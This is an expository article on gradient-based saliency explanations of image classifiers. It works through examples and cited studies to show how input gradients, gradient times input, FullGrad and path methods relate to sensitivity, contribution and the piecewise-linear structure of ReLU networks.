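# Gradient-based explanations of neural networks and what they miss about model behaviour

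## What a gradient explanation is and what it is asked to show

A gradient explanation uses derivatives to account for a single output of a neural network. It gives each input feature a number, the rate at which the output would change if that feature changed slightly, and presents the features with the largest numbers as the reasons for the output. For an image classifier, the features are pixel values, and software can draw the numbers as a second image of the same size, called a saliency map, which is bright where the derivative is large. The method needs little computation and works on any differentiable network. It is harder to tell how fully the explanation captures what determines the output.

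*Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, shows a map for a photograph of a dog next to a copy of the book. VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, labels this one "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The map is bright on the dog but also, oddly, in some areas around the book.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" Here the user wants to know whether the book helped produce the answer "greyhound". The map does not settle this, because the bright patches may mark something that raised the score or may be noise. Nobody has an independent record of which pixels the network used, so nobody can check the map by looking at it. A map that covers the dog looks plausible to a person, but plausibility is separate from faithfulness, the degree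 to which an explanation matches what the model computes.

The difference matters when a classifier has learned a shortcut. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) describes a cat-and-dog classifier whose training pictures of cats all carried a watermark. It did well on test pictures of the same kind but called almost every animal a dog when there were no watermarks. A developer who had only pictures like those in the training set would need an explanation to find the fault. A melanoma classifier certified as a medical device in Europe had a similar problem. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) studied it on 130 skin lesions, 23 of them melanomas, in *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They used plain gradient maps to link its raised rate of false alarms to the blue ink surgeons use to mark the skin.

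Medical imaging still uses such maps widely, at least in research. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations. Of these, 37 used methods that score input features or regions, and gradient-based methods made up 45 of the 101 uses of any method. The plain saliency map accounted for five uses, and Grad-CAM, which takes the gradient at a late layer of the network and yields a coarser map, accounted for 20. The gap is wider in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (2026), where 47 of the 127 studies explained their classifiers, 31 with Grad-CAM and three with saliency maps. Some new systems still use the plain map, such as *OculusNet* (2025), a web-based classifier of retinal disease.

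Ud Din and colleagues report that adoption in clinics is limited. They also report that in 24 of the 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust, various kinds of explanations increased it. That increase in trust would be the same whether or not the maps were faithful.

### From pixels to a score, and back

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers x_i from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a constant called the bias:

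z_j = Σ_i w_ji·x_i + b_j

It then passes z_j through an activation function f and sends the result to the next layer. Without activation functions, a stack of layers would compute only a weighted sum of its inputs. The most common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. Older networks often use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, or tanh, which has the same S shape but ranges from −1 to 1. Both are nearly flat when z is far from zero, which is called saturation.

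The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit S_c. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

P_c = e^(S_c) / Σ_k e^(S_k)

The 35% for "greyhound" is a probability, so it depends on the logits of all 1,000 classes. Its gradient can therefore differ from the gradient of the "greyhound" logit.

The input gradient is the vector of derivatives ∂S_c/∂x_i of the chosen logit S_c with respect to each input feature x_i, at one particular input. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients for training, computes all these derivatives in a single backward pass. One could also estimate them by nudging each pixel value in turn, but that would require running the network again for every pixel. Backpropagation starts with the value 1 at the chosen logit and works back towards the input. At each unit it multiplies by the slope of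 the activation function at the value z_j the unit had in the forward pass, and on each connection it multiplies by the weight. Where several paths lead back to the same feature, it adds their contributions.

The gradient of a small network with two pixels, p and q, can be computed by hand. Unit A computes ReLU(p − q), unit B computes ReLU(q − 3), and the logit is S = 3A + 5B. When p = 2 and q = 1, A receives 1 and outputs 1, B receives −2 and outputs 0, and S is 3. The backward pass starts with the derivative of S with respect to each unit's output, which is 3 for A and 5 for B. It multiplies each derivative by the slope of that unit's ReLU, which is 1 for A and 0 for B, giving 3 and 0. Pixel p enters A with weight 1, so its derivative is 3. Pixel q enters A with weight −1, so its derivative is −3. The gradient is (3, −3), and B contributes nothing to it.

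### The linear model and the two investments

Explanation is easiest for a model with no activation functions at all:

f(x) = w·x + b

Here w·x stands for w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 and so on. The gradient is w at every input, and the output is exactly the sum of the constant b and one term w_i·x_i per feature. Anyone who knows w, b and x can answer any question about the model by arithmetic, though people can still disagree about which calculation to do.

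Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a model of the capital C that two investments will produce in ten years:

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

Suppose, with their amounts slightly adapted, that x1 is $100,000 and x2 is $10,000, so the capital is $205,000. An investor with one more dollar to place should add it to x2, where it will bring in $10 instead of $1.05. An accountant using the same model and the same facts to explain where the $205,000 came from will rank x1 first instead, because it supplied $105,000 and x2 supplied $100,000.

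The investor reads off the gradient. The accountant multiplies the gradient by the input, and the same recipe, applied to a network, is a well-known explanation method called gradient times input:

R_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

The attribution R_i is the score that the method assigns to feature i. According to Ancona and colleagues, the method's inventors first proposed multiplying the gradient by the input to get sharper maps. The multiplication has a better justification in a linear model, where the products add up to exactly f(x) − b. In a network with activation functions, the products need not add up to this value, and each may or may not be a good estimate of what its feature contributed.

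The accountant's figures also depend on comparing the portfolio with an empty one. If the comparison portfolio instead held $50,000 of x1, x1's contribution would fall to $52,500, and x2, at $100,000, would become the larger contributor. The input used for comparison is called the baseline, and for images it is often a black picture. The slopes of a linear model, here 1.05 and 10, do not depend on the baseline.

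Ancona and colleagues call the investor's kind of answer local attribution and the accountant's global attribution, and they write that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear. In a linear model, one can compute the contributions exactly from the slopes, the amounts and the baseline, but their own example shows that ranking the inputs by slope can still give a different order than ranking them by contribution.

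### Sensitivity, contribution and use

A decision can depend on the two investments in different ways even when the slopes and contributions stay the same. Suppose a bank will grant a loan if C is at least $150,000. Without x1 the capital falls to $100,000, and without x2 it falls to $105,000, so the loan depends on having both. If the bank instead requires $90,000, it refuses the loan only if both investments are missing.

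So a person who asks why a model gave its output may have any of three questions in mind:

- What would a small change in this feature do to the output? This is sensitivity.
- How much of the output, or of its difference from a baseline, does this feature account for? This is contribution.
- Which features does the model rely on, so that changing them would change the decision? This is use.

The developer of the cat-and-dog classifier wants to know what the model uses. The direct way to find out is to change the picture and run the model again. Google PAIR did this by covering parts of a cat picture with a black box, and the prediction changed when the box hid the bottom left corner, where the watermark was. With a finer grid of smaller boxes, the corner no longer stood out, because each box alone hid too little of the picture to have the effect of several together. The $90,000 loan presents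 the same problem, since removing one thing at a time seems to make no difference.

The input gradient measures sensitivity by definition, so no experiment is needed to establish that it does. Reading a saliency map as evidence of contribution or use requires some further reason to think that these match sensitivity for the network and input at hand. Most users of saliency maps want to know about use, and the greyhound map is easy to read that way because a bright patch on the book looks like evidence that the network relied on the book.

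### Where the method came from

Early work presented the gradient fairly clearly as a measure of sensitivity, meaning how a prediction would change if the input changed. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient of the predicted class probability as an "explanation vector" for a single case. The sign of each entry shows whether the probability would rise or fall if that feature increased, and the size shows how strong the effect would be. Their main application was drug discovery. Sensitivity is useful there because chemists modify a promising compound in the hope of improving it, and they want to know which change would make it less likely to cause mutations.

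Baehrens and colleagues trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that outputs probabilities, on 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 other compounds and ranked the substructures by average gradient. Nine of ten substructures already known to cause mutations ranked near the top, while the five known to counteract them had a mean rank of 138 out of 142. The vectors also reflected an exception chemists had known since the 1980s, that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides, one of the harmful groups. Epoxides had gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained them. These results are good evidence that gradients can recover what a model has learned, but the model was smooth and had few features, each meaningful on its own, whereas a single pixel is not. They also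 noted that the vector can be zero at a point where a feature plainly matters.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to large image classifiers. Their starting point was the linear model. If the score of class c were S_c(I) = w_c·I + b_c, with the image I written out as one long list of pixel values, then, they argued, the magnitude of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. The score of a deep network is nothing like linear in the image. Near a given image I_0, however, one can replace it by its first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function with the same value and the same slopes at that point:

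S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I_0

The input gradient w gives the weights of a local linear model. To make a map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry of w and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel.

The investment example shows what is wrong with the first step. The output is more sensitive to x2, whose weight is almost ten times that of x1, but x2 contributes less. Ancona and colleagues point out that taking the absolute value also makes pixels that count against the class look the same as pixels that count for it.

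Simonyan and colleagues offered a second reading, in which the map marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. That describes sensitivity accurately. They added that such pixels can be expected to lie on the object, and found some support for this when they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but the network Simonyan and colleagues used had never been given information about where objects were. The boxes also depended on a colour-based segmentation step, which spread the bright region over the rest of the object. A map can also highlight the right object without showing how much of the score came from that object, or whether the network would have given the same answer without it.

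The linear approximation also has a constant term b, which does not appear in the map. For the approximation to match the network at I_0, b must equal S_c(I_0) − w·I_0, which can be a large part of the score.

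## Why a ReLU network is linear at each input, and what its gradient leaves out

Simonyan and colleagues replaced a network with a linear function that only approximates it near the input. If all the network's activation functions are ReLUs, the linear function matches the network exactly in a small region around almost every input. We can therefore write out the linear function's weights and constant in full and see which parts of the network's computation end up in the gradient.

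### From the on/off pattern to a linear function

Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, write the ReLU as a multiplication:

ReLU(z) = z·φ(z), where φ(z) is 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise

The activation pattern at an input is the list of these 1s and 0s for all the units. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) points out that fixing this pattern makes the network a linear model.

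Take a network with two hidden layers. The matrices W1 and W2 hold their weights, the vectors b1 and b2 hold their biases, and the output has a row of weights w3 and a bias b3:

f(x) = w3·ReLU(W2·ReLU(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

Run the network once on the input and note which units are on. Let D1 be the diagonal matrix with the first layer's 1s and 0s on its diagonal, so that multiplying by D1 keeps the units that are on and erases the rest, and let D2 be the same for the second layer. Putting these matrices in place of the ReLUs gives

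f(x) = w3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

Only multiplication and addition remain, so one can multiply out the brackets and collect everything that contains x:

f(x) = (w3·D2·W2·D1·W1)·x + (w3·D2·W2·D1·b1 + w3·D2·b2 + b3)

f(x) = W(x)·x + b(x)

*Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) contains the same calculation for three hidden layers, and adding more layers only makes the products longer. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives the general theorem, in which each region of the input space has its own linear model. The result also applies to most image classifiers built with ReLUs, such as VGG-16, because convolution and pooling are linear for a given input, as Lim and colleagues note.

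W(x) is the input gradient, because the ReLU slopes in backpropagation are the same 1s and 0s that fill D1 and D2. W(x) and b(x) depend on the input only through the pattern, so they stay constant across a linear region. Each unit sets one boundary of the region, since its z must keep the same sign, and Lee and colleagues show that the region is a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat sides and no dents. On a boundary the function has a kink and no derivative, so the linear form holds at almost every input.

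### Without biases, the products add up

If all the biases are zero, b(x) vanishes and f(x) = W(x)·x. Gradient times input then adds up to the output exactly. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove this by scaling the input. Multiplying x by a positive number k multiplies every z in the first layer by k. No unit switches on or off, so the outputs of the layer also grow by the factor k, and the same happens in every later layer:

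f(kx) = k·f(x)

Now let k be 1 + ε, with ε very small. The right side is f(x) + ε·f(x). By the definition of the gradient, the left side is f(x) + ε·(∇f(x)·x). The two are equal only if ∇f(x)·x = f(x).

*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) concludes that input attributions alone can decompose a class score completely in such a "zero-bias" network. Although the attributions add up to the score, each one may be a poor estimate of its feature's effect. Consider f = ReLU(x1 − x2) at (3, 2), where the output is 1. The gradient is (1, −1), and multiplying it by the inputs gives 3 and −2, which add up to 1. But setting x1 to zero lowers the output by only 1, because the unit switches off when x1 reaches 2. The output would fall by 3 if the unit could keep falling below zero.

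### With biases, there is a remainder

Srinivas and Fleuret extend the identity with a standard trick. They treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, which turns the network into one without biases and with a longer input. The identity then becomes

f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b

The second term is the sum, over every bias in the network, of the bias times the derivative of the output with respect to it. It equals b(x).

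A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows both terms at work:

f = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5

At (2, 1) the first unit receives 2 and the second receives 1, so both are on and the output is 4 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. The first unit adds (2, 2) to the gradient and the second adds (−1, 1), so the gradient is (1, 3). Gradient times input is 1·2 + 3·1 = 5. The biases account for the remaining −1.5. The first unit's bias of −1 is multiplied by its output weight of 2 and contributes −2, the second unit has no bias, and the final constant adds 0.5.

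At (1, 2) the second unit receives −1 and is off. The output is 4.5 and the gradient is (2, 2). Anyone who had carried the linear form over from (2, 1) would have predicted 1 + 6 − 1.5 = 5.5. The network has four such forms in all:

| First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + 3·x2 − 1.5 |
| on | off | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1.5 |
| off | on | −x1 + x2 + 0.5 |
| off | off | 0.5 |

A saliency map at (2, 1) would show only the gradient sizes, 1 and 3. It omits the constant term, −1.5, so even someone who knows the input cannot work out the output from the map. The products of gradient and input also do not give the change from a baseline. They add up to 5, but the output is only 3 higher than its value of 0.5 at (0, 0).

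The map also omits the activation pattern that determined which of the four linear forms applies. The derivative of 1 for x1 is the sum of a contribution of 2 through one unit and −1 through the other, but the map shows only the sum. It also doesn't show that the second unit switches off where x2 exceeds x1. Lee and colleagues note that two regions with different patterns may even have the same gradient.

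### How much the biases matter

Changing the last constant in the example from 0.5 to −50 would leave every gradient the same. In a classifier, that change would almost certainly stop the model from ever predicting the class. Srinivas and Fleuret make the same point with a network of one hidden unit. Changing its output bias never changes the input gradient, and changing its hidden bias does so only if the change is large enough to switch the unit on or off.

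In a large network, b(x) is one number per logit, but it comes from the weights and biases of all the layers and differs from image to image. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, argue that explanations should therefore account for it, and they propose to pass it back through the layers and divide it among the input features. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that a model using only the bias term still classifies more than 30% of the test images in CIFAR-100 correctly. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, so guessing would give 1%. The constant term carries information about the image because it depends on which units are on, which in turn depends on the image.

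An ablation test, by contrast, suggests that bias terms add little to an explanation map. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) built maps from gradients and bias terms for a vision transformer, an image classifier that works on patches of the picture. Leaving out the bias terms lowered the maps' scores for finding influential patches and for outlining the object by only 0.2% to 0.4%. The test covered one network and used a modified gradient. The two findings are compatible, because biases may help to tell 100 classes apart and still do little to change which patches of one picture rank highest.

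Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, argue that biases act mainly by shifting which units are on, and that they can be left out of the sum as long as their effect on the pattern is kept. The earlier two-pixel network, S = 3·ReLU(p − q) + 5·ReLU(q − 3), fits this description. At p = 2 and q = 1, the only unit with a bias is off, so the bias term b(x) is zero and gradient times input gives the whole score of 3. Without the bias of −3, however, that unit would be on and the score would be 8. So b(x) is a poor measure of how much the biases matter, and adding it to the explanation corrects the total without showing what the biases did.

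### Can one set of scores hold everything?

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can have both of two properties that people commonly want. Their proof uses the fact that a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters (D weights and one constant), while a saliency map has only D numbers.

Srinivas and Fleuret call the first property "weak dependence". Within a linear region, the map may depend only on that region's weights and constant, not on where in the region the input lies. The input gradient has this property. The second property is completeness. Sarpong and Commey use the usual definition, in which the attributions must add up to the output minus the output at a baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret require only that some fixed rule can compute the output from the map and the input, or the difference between two outputs from two maps and two inputs.

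The proof is by contradiction. Under weak dependence, the method turns the D + 1 numbers of a region into D scores, so, they argue, two different linear models must receive the same map. By completeness, a rule computes the output from the map and the input, so both models must give the same output at every input in the region. But two linear functions that agree on a whole region have the same weights and the same constant, which contradicts the assumption that the models differ.

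Counting alone does not justify the step from D + 1 numbers to a shared map. Two real numbers can be packed into one by alternating their decimal digits, so a method could hide the constant in its first score without losing any information. Nobody could read such scores, and they could jump after a tiny change to the network. If the scores must also vary continuously with the weights and the constant, a standard theorem of topology rules out this trick and the proof holds.

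Srinivas and Fleuret also list exceptions to their proof. It does not apply to networks without biases, since the gradient and the input are then enough to compute the output. The version with a baseline also does not apply when the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region, because subtracting one output from the other cancels the constant. They call these corner cases, which seems fair for trained networks with a black image as the baseline.

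Under the usual definition of completeness, the conflict can be shown without a proof about parameters. Scores that stay fixed across a region have a fixed sum, which cannot match an output that varies there. The example of the two investments shows this even in a model with no constant term. The slopes are the same for every portfolio, while the accountant's figures change with the amounts invested, as they should.

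This casts doubt on weak dependence as a requirement for every explanation. It suits a measure of sensitivity, but a measure of contribution ought to violate it. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that is x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1 and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. They apply integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, here (0, 0). At (4, 4) it credits x1 with 10 and x2 with 6. At (1.5, 1.5), in the same linear region, it credits them with 2.5 and 3.5. They find the reversal counter-intuitive, because the output is more sensitive to x1 at both points. But the scores make sense as a measure of contribution, because x2 has the steeper slope for the first two thirds of the path from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5). The proof shows that one set of D scores cannot measure both sensitivity and contribution, but it does not show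 that a set designed to measure one of them is wrong.

### Full-gradients and the FullGrad map

Srinivas and Fleuret get both properties by using more numbers. Their full-gradients consist of the D entries of the input gradient and, for each of the network's F biases, the bias times the output's derivative with respect to it. These D + F numbers are constant within a linear region, and together with the input they give the output exactly.

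The extra scores belong to units inside the network. They are also useful because single pixels, like the small boxes over the watermark, rarely matter on their own, whereas a unit that responds to a patch of the image can represent many pixels at once.

In the worked example, the full-gradients at (2, 1) are (1, 3) for the inputs and (−2, 0, 0.5) for the biases. At (1, 2) they are (2, 2) and again (−2, 0, 0.5). The second unit switches off between the two points, but its bias is zero, so its bias score is 0 at both. The bias scores supply the missing −1.5 but not the activation pattern, so a reader could not tell from the five numbers at (2, 1) that the output at (1, 2) is 4.5 instead of 5.5.

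Full-gradients can also give no credit to an input that affects the output. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the full-gradients credit the whole output of 1 to the leading constant, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Srinivas and Fleuret count this way of assigning credit as an advantage because it requires no choice of baseline, but it doesn't show a user what x had to do with the result.

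To get a picture out of the full-gradients, they use the layout of convolutional networks. A convolutional filter applies the same bias at every position in the image, so its bias scores form a small map of their own. The FullGrad map adds these to gradient times input:

FullGrad(x) = ψ(∇ₓf ⊙ x) + Σ ψ(bias scores of one filter)

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the sum runs over all filters in all layers. The function ψ prepares each map for display by taking absolute values, rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1, and enlarging the map to the size of the image. Without ψ, the entries would add up to the output, except for the contribution of biases in fully connected layers, which are left out because they have no position in the image. Applying ψ breaks this sum. Taking absolute values makes evidence for and against the class look alike, and rescaling gives a filter whose biases hardly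 affect the score the same range of brightness as one that dominates it. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that FullGrad is an approximation and, like any saliency map, cannot have both properties.

### How FullGrad did in tests

Srinivas and Fleuret first blacked out the most salient pixels of ImageNet photographs and measured how much the output of a VGG-16 changed. Several methods did no better than choosing pixels at random, because scattered black dots disrupt the network's output wherever they are. So they blacked out the least salient pixels instead and looked for the smallest change. FullGrad produced a smaller change than the input gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image.

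In a second test, on CIFAR-100, they removed the most salient pixels from every image and trained a new network on what was left. Its accuracy fell furthest when they used FullGrad to choose the pixels. They acknowledge that the new network may pick up cues that the old one didn't use, including the positions of the removed pixels.

Further tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gave less favourable results. One task was to turn an 8 into a 3 by deleting the pixels that are evidence for 8 and against 3. The other was again to delete the least salient pixels. These tests used FullGrad without the rescaling step, as well as a variant that kept the signs.

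| Test on MNIST | Random | Gradient | Integrated gradients | FullGrad | FullGrad with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning 8 into 3, change in log-odds (higher is better) | 1.41 | 11.92 | 10.81 | 8.26 | 12.93 |
| Deleting 50% of pixels, relative change in output (lower is better) | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Deleting 70% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Deleting 90% | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

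On the first task, FullGrad did worse than the plain gradient. Keeping the signs put FullGrad ahead by only 1 point, with standard deviations around 18. On the second task, keeping the signs made FullGrad worse, and integrated gradients did best. That result is weak evidence for integrated gradients, because most of an MNIST picture is black. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of exactly zero, and "deleting" a black pixel by painting it black changes nothing.

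Srinivas and Fleuret recommend choosing ψ to suit the measure and the data one cares about. This is sensible for making maps, but it weakens the tests as evidence for the theory, because changing ψ can change the ranking of the methods without changing the identity behind the full-gradients.

### Other activation functions

The identity seems to need ReLUs, but Srinivas and Fleuret extend it to any smooth activation function σ. At the value z that a unit receives, they replace σ by its tangent:

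σ(z) = σ′(z)·z + b_σ

They call the leftover b_σ an implicit bias. For a ReLU it is zero. For a sigmoid at z = 5, the output is about 0.99 and the slope about 0.007, so the slope times z is about 0.03 and the implicit bias is about 0.96. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations, subtracts fixed averages after training. They call these averages implicit biases too, and report that these are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

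With this extension the identity holds for every differentiable network, but it is no longer very informative. It is true by definition, because Srinivas and Fleuret define the implicit bias as whatever the input gradient does not account for. The implicit bias also changes continuously with the input, whereas the bias term of a ReLU network is constant within a region.

Mehri and colleagues call a function "FullGrad-complete" if its output equals gradient times input plus terms for the biases that the network actually stores. They prove that ReLU networks made of the classical layers meet this condition. Transformers do not, because of how normalisation and multiplication respond to scaling. A normalisation layer divides its input by the input's own standard deviation, so doubling the input barely changes the result. If f(kx) = f(x) exactly, then ∇f(x)·x = 0. Where two branches of a network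 multiply each other, doubling the input quadruples the result, and gradient times input adds up to twice the output. On seven vision transformers, the full-gradient total differed from the output by 11.0 on average, compared with 8.3 for gradient times input alone, so including the bias terms increased the error.

Mehri and colleagues reduced the error to 0.0 by treating the normalising factors, attention weights and similar multipliers as constants during the backward pass. They use this result to check their theory and code. The error would be zero for any decomposition built to add up.

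### Splitting the gradient into paths

Full-gradients leave out the on/off pattern, which some later work has tried to include. Expanding the linear form down to single weights turns f(x) into a sum over paths. Each path starts at one input feature or one bias and passes through one unit per layer, and its term is the product of the weights along the way. A path is active, and counts toward the sum, only if every unit on it is on. The gradient with respect to a feature is the sum over all active paths that start there, and this summing can lose much of the information about individual paths.

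Lim and colleagues give an example that amounts to this network:

f = ReLU(A − B + 2) − 1, with A = ReLU(x2 − x1) and B = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4)

A positive output means the positive class. At (1, 4), A is 3, B is 1 and the output is 3. The path through A contributes (−1, 1) to the gradient and the path through B contributes (−1, −1), so the gradient is (−2, 0). Its x2 component is zero even though x2 affects the output through both paths, because increasing x2 pushes the output towards the positive class through A and equally away from it through B.

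Their method keeps only paths whose units support the class in question. Here it keeps the path through A, so x2 reappears as evidence for the positive class. For an image of a fox, they found one path that highlighted the eyes and another that highlighted an ear. However, the selected paths no longer add up to the network's output. The path through A, with the constants, gives 4 instead of 3. The explanation is more consistent because it omits the evidence against the class, which a user investigating a mistake may need to see.

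They tested the maps on a VGG-16 with ten ImageNet classes, averaging its performance as they inserted or deleted pixels in order of importance. Insertion, where higher is better, gave 0.936 for the path method, 0.883 for gradient times input and 0.822 for the plain gradient. Deletion, where lower is better, gave 0.179, 0.215 and 0.255 for the same three methods. Two versions of integrated gradients did slightly better on deletion, with 0.176 and 0.168. The path method's maps and scores depend on how many layers and units it is set to include.

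Satkiewicz and colleagues use the same sum over paths but object to weighting each unit by either 1 or 0, because a unit just below its threshold contributes nothing to the gradient even though a slightly different picture would have switched it on. In the backward pass only, they replace each 1 or 0 with a number in between that depends on how far z is from zero, so the network's output doesn't change. At (1, 2) in the worked example, the second unit receives −1 and would get a weight of about 0.05 with their usual setting, instead of 0. On two ReLU networks, this did better than the corresponding gradient methods in 33 of 40 comparisons, which measured faithfulness, stability and whether the map falls on the right object. The gain suggests that plain gradient maps are poor partly because of units close to their thresholds. A unit far below its threshold still gets almost no weight, however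 important it would be if it switched on.

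## How far from the input the linear description holds

The linear form of a ReLU network is exact only inside the linear region that contains the input. It describes a slightly different input, such as the same photograph with one patch darkened, only if that input lies in the same region or if the regions in between have nearly the same gradient. How far the linear description holds therefore depends on how large the regions are and how much the gradient changes from one to the next.

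### The distance to the edge of a region

Inside a region, the value z that a hidden unit receives is a linear function of the input, just as the output is. The unit switches where z reaches zero, and these points form a flat surface. Since z changes fastest along its own gradient ∇z, at a rate equal to the gradient's length ‖∇z‖, the shortest path from the input to that surface has length |z| / ‖∇z‖. The region ends at the nearest of these surfaces:

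distance to the edge = the minimum over all units of |z| / ‖∇z‖

Lee and colleagues use this formula to find a radius within which the gradient provably stays the same. In deeper layers, ∇z depends on which earlier units are on, but the formula is still exact because no unit switches before the input reaches the nearest surface.

The earlier network with two hidden units is f = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5. At the input (2, 1), the first unit receives 2 and its gradient (1, 1) has length 1.414, so the surface where it switches is 2/1.414 = 1.414 away. The second unit receives 1 and its gradient (1, −1) has the same length, so its surface is 1/1.414 = 0.707 away. The nearest edge of the region is therefore 0.707 from the input, at (1.5, 1.5). The region extends further in other directions, and it has no edge in the direction where both inputs rise by the same amount, because neither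 unit ever switches.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) give the formula for other distance measures in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*. If distance is measured by the largest change to any single feature, the distance to the edge is |z| divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ∇z. In the example this is 1/2, because lowering x1 by 0.5 and raising x2 by 0.5 reaches the edge.

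Croce and colleagues also compare the distance from an input to the edge of its linear region with its distance to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Because the classifier is linear within the region, the distance at which its linear form would predict another class is easy to compute. If that distance is shorter than the distance to the edge, it is exactly the size of the smallest change that alters the decision. If the edge is nearer, the calculation shows only that no change smaller than the distance to the edge can alter the decision. They found that the regions of ordinarily trained networks are too small for this guarantee to be of much use.

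### Measurements on small networks

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in a network with random weights, the average distance from an input to the edge of its linear region is at least a constant divided by N, the number of units. They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST to accuracies of 95–98% and measured the distance at 10,000 points. The average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. For a network of 200 units, that would be between 0.002 and 0.0075.

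Lee and colleagues measured a median distance of 6×10⁻⁴ for an ordinary four-layer network with 98% accuracy on MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of this size spread evenly over the 784 pixels alters each by about 0.005 of a step on the 0-to-255 scale used in image files. The 10,000 test images lay in 10,000 different linear regions, each with a different gradient.

Hanin and Rolnick's 2019 results come from small networks and an easy task, and region size may also depend on how long training lasts. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, reproduced other researchers' finding that the number of regions near the data drops sharply very late in training, as the network becomes harder to fool with small changes to its input. Hanin and Rolnick followed their networks for 20 passes through the data, which may have been too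 few to see this drop.

### Crossing an edge may change little

When an input crosses an edge, the gradient changes by the switching unit's own gradient multiplied by its effect on the output. In the two-unit network, crossing the line x1 = x2 changes the gradient from (1, 3) to (2, 2). If the second unit's output weight were −0.001 instead of −1, the regions would have the same shape and size, but the gradient would change only from (1.999, 2.001) to (2, 2).

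In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) found that a network's gradient in one linear region is closely related to its gradients in neighbouring regions. Their main networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 units each and classified MNIST digits. Batch normalisation weakened the relation slightly.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, showed that the number of regions can be a misleading guide to how non-linear a network is. They moved along a straight line between two inputs and measured how far the output strayed from a straight line between its two end values. They tested ResNets, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output, trained on small photographs with 20% of the labels scrambled. As the networks got wider, the number of regions kept growing, but the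 deviation rose and then fell, leaving the widest networks closer to linear than some narrower ones.

The distance to the edge is therefore only a lower limit on how far the linear description is useful. Finding the actual limit requires changing the input and comparing the network's response with the linear prediction.

### How far the linear prediction holds in larger image models

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for seven trained image encoders, including ResNet-50, several vision transformers and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, from which a classifier can compute logits. The method compares responses rather than counting regions, so it also works for networks without ReLUs.

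They changed each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs along 2,048 random directions by increasing amounts, measured in gray levels. One gray level is a typical change per pixel of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. They recorded the first amount at which the features' movement differed from the linear prediction by more than 10%, in either distance or direction.

The linear prediction failed at a median change of 0.05 gray levels for CLIP and 0.31 for DINOv2, with the other five encoders in between. Storing an image with whole-number pixel values introduces a rounding error of about 0.29 gray levels, so for six of the seven encoders, the prediction typically failed at changes smaller than this rounding error. With a tolerance of 50%, the medians ranged from 0.17 to 1.23 gray levels.

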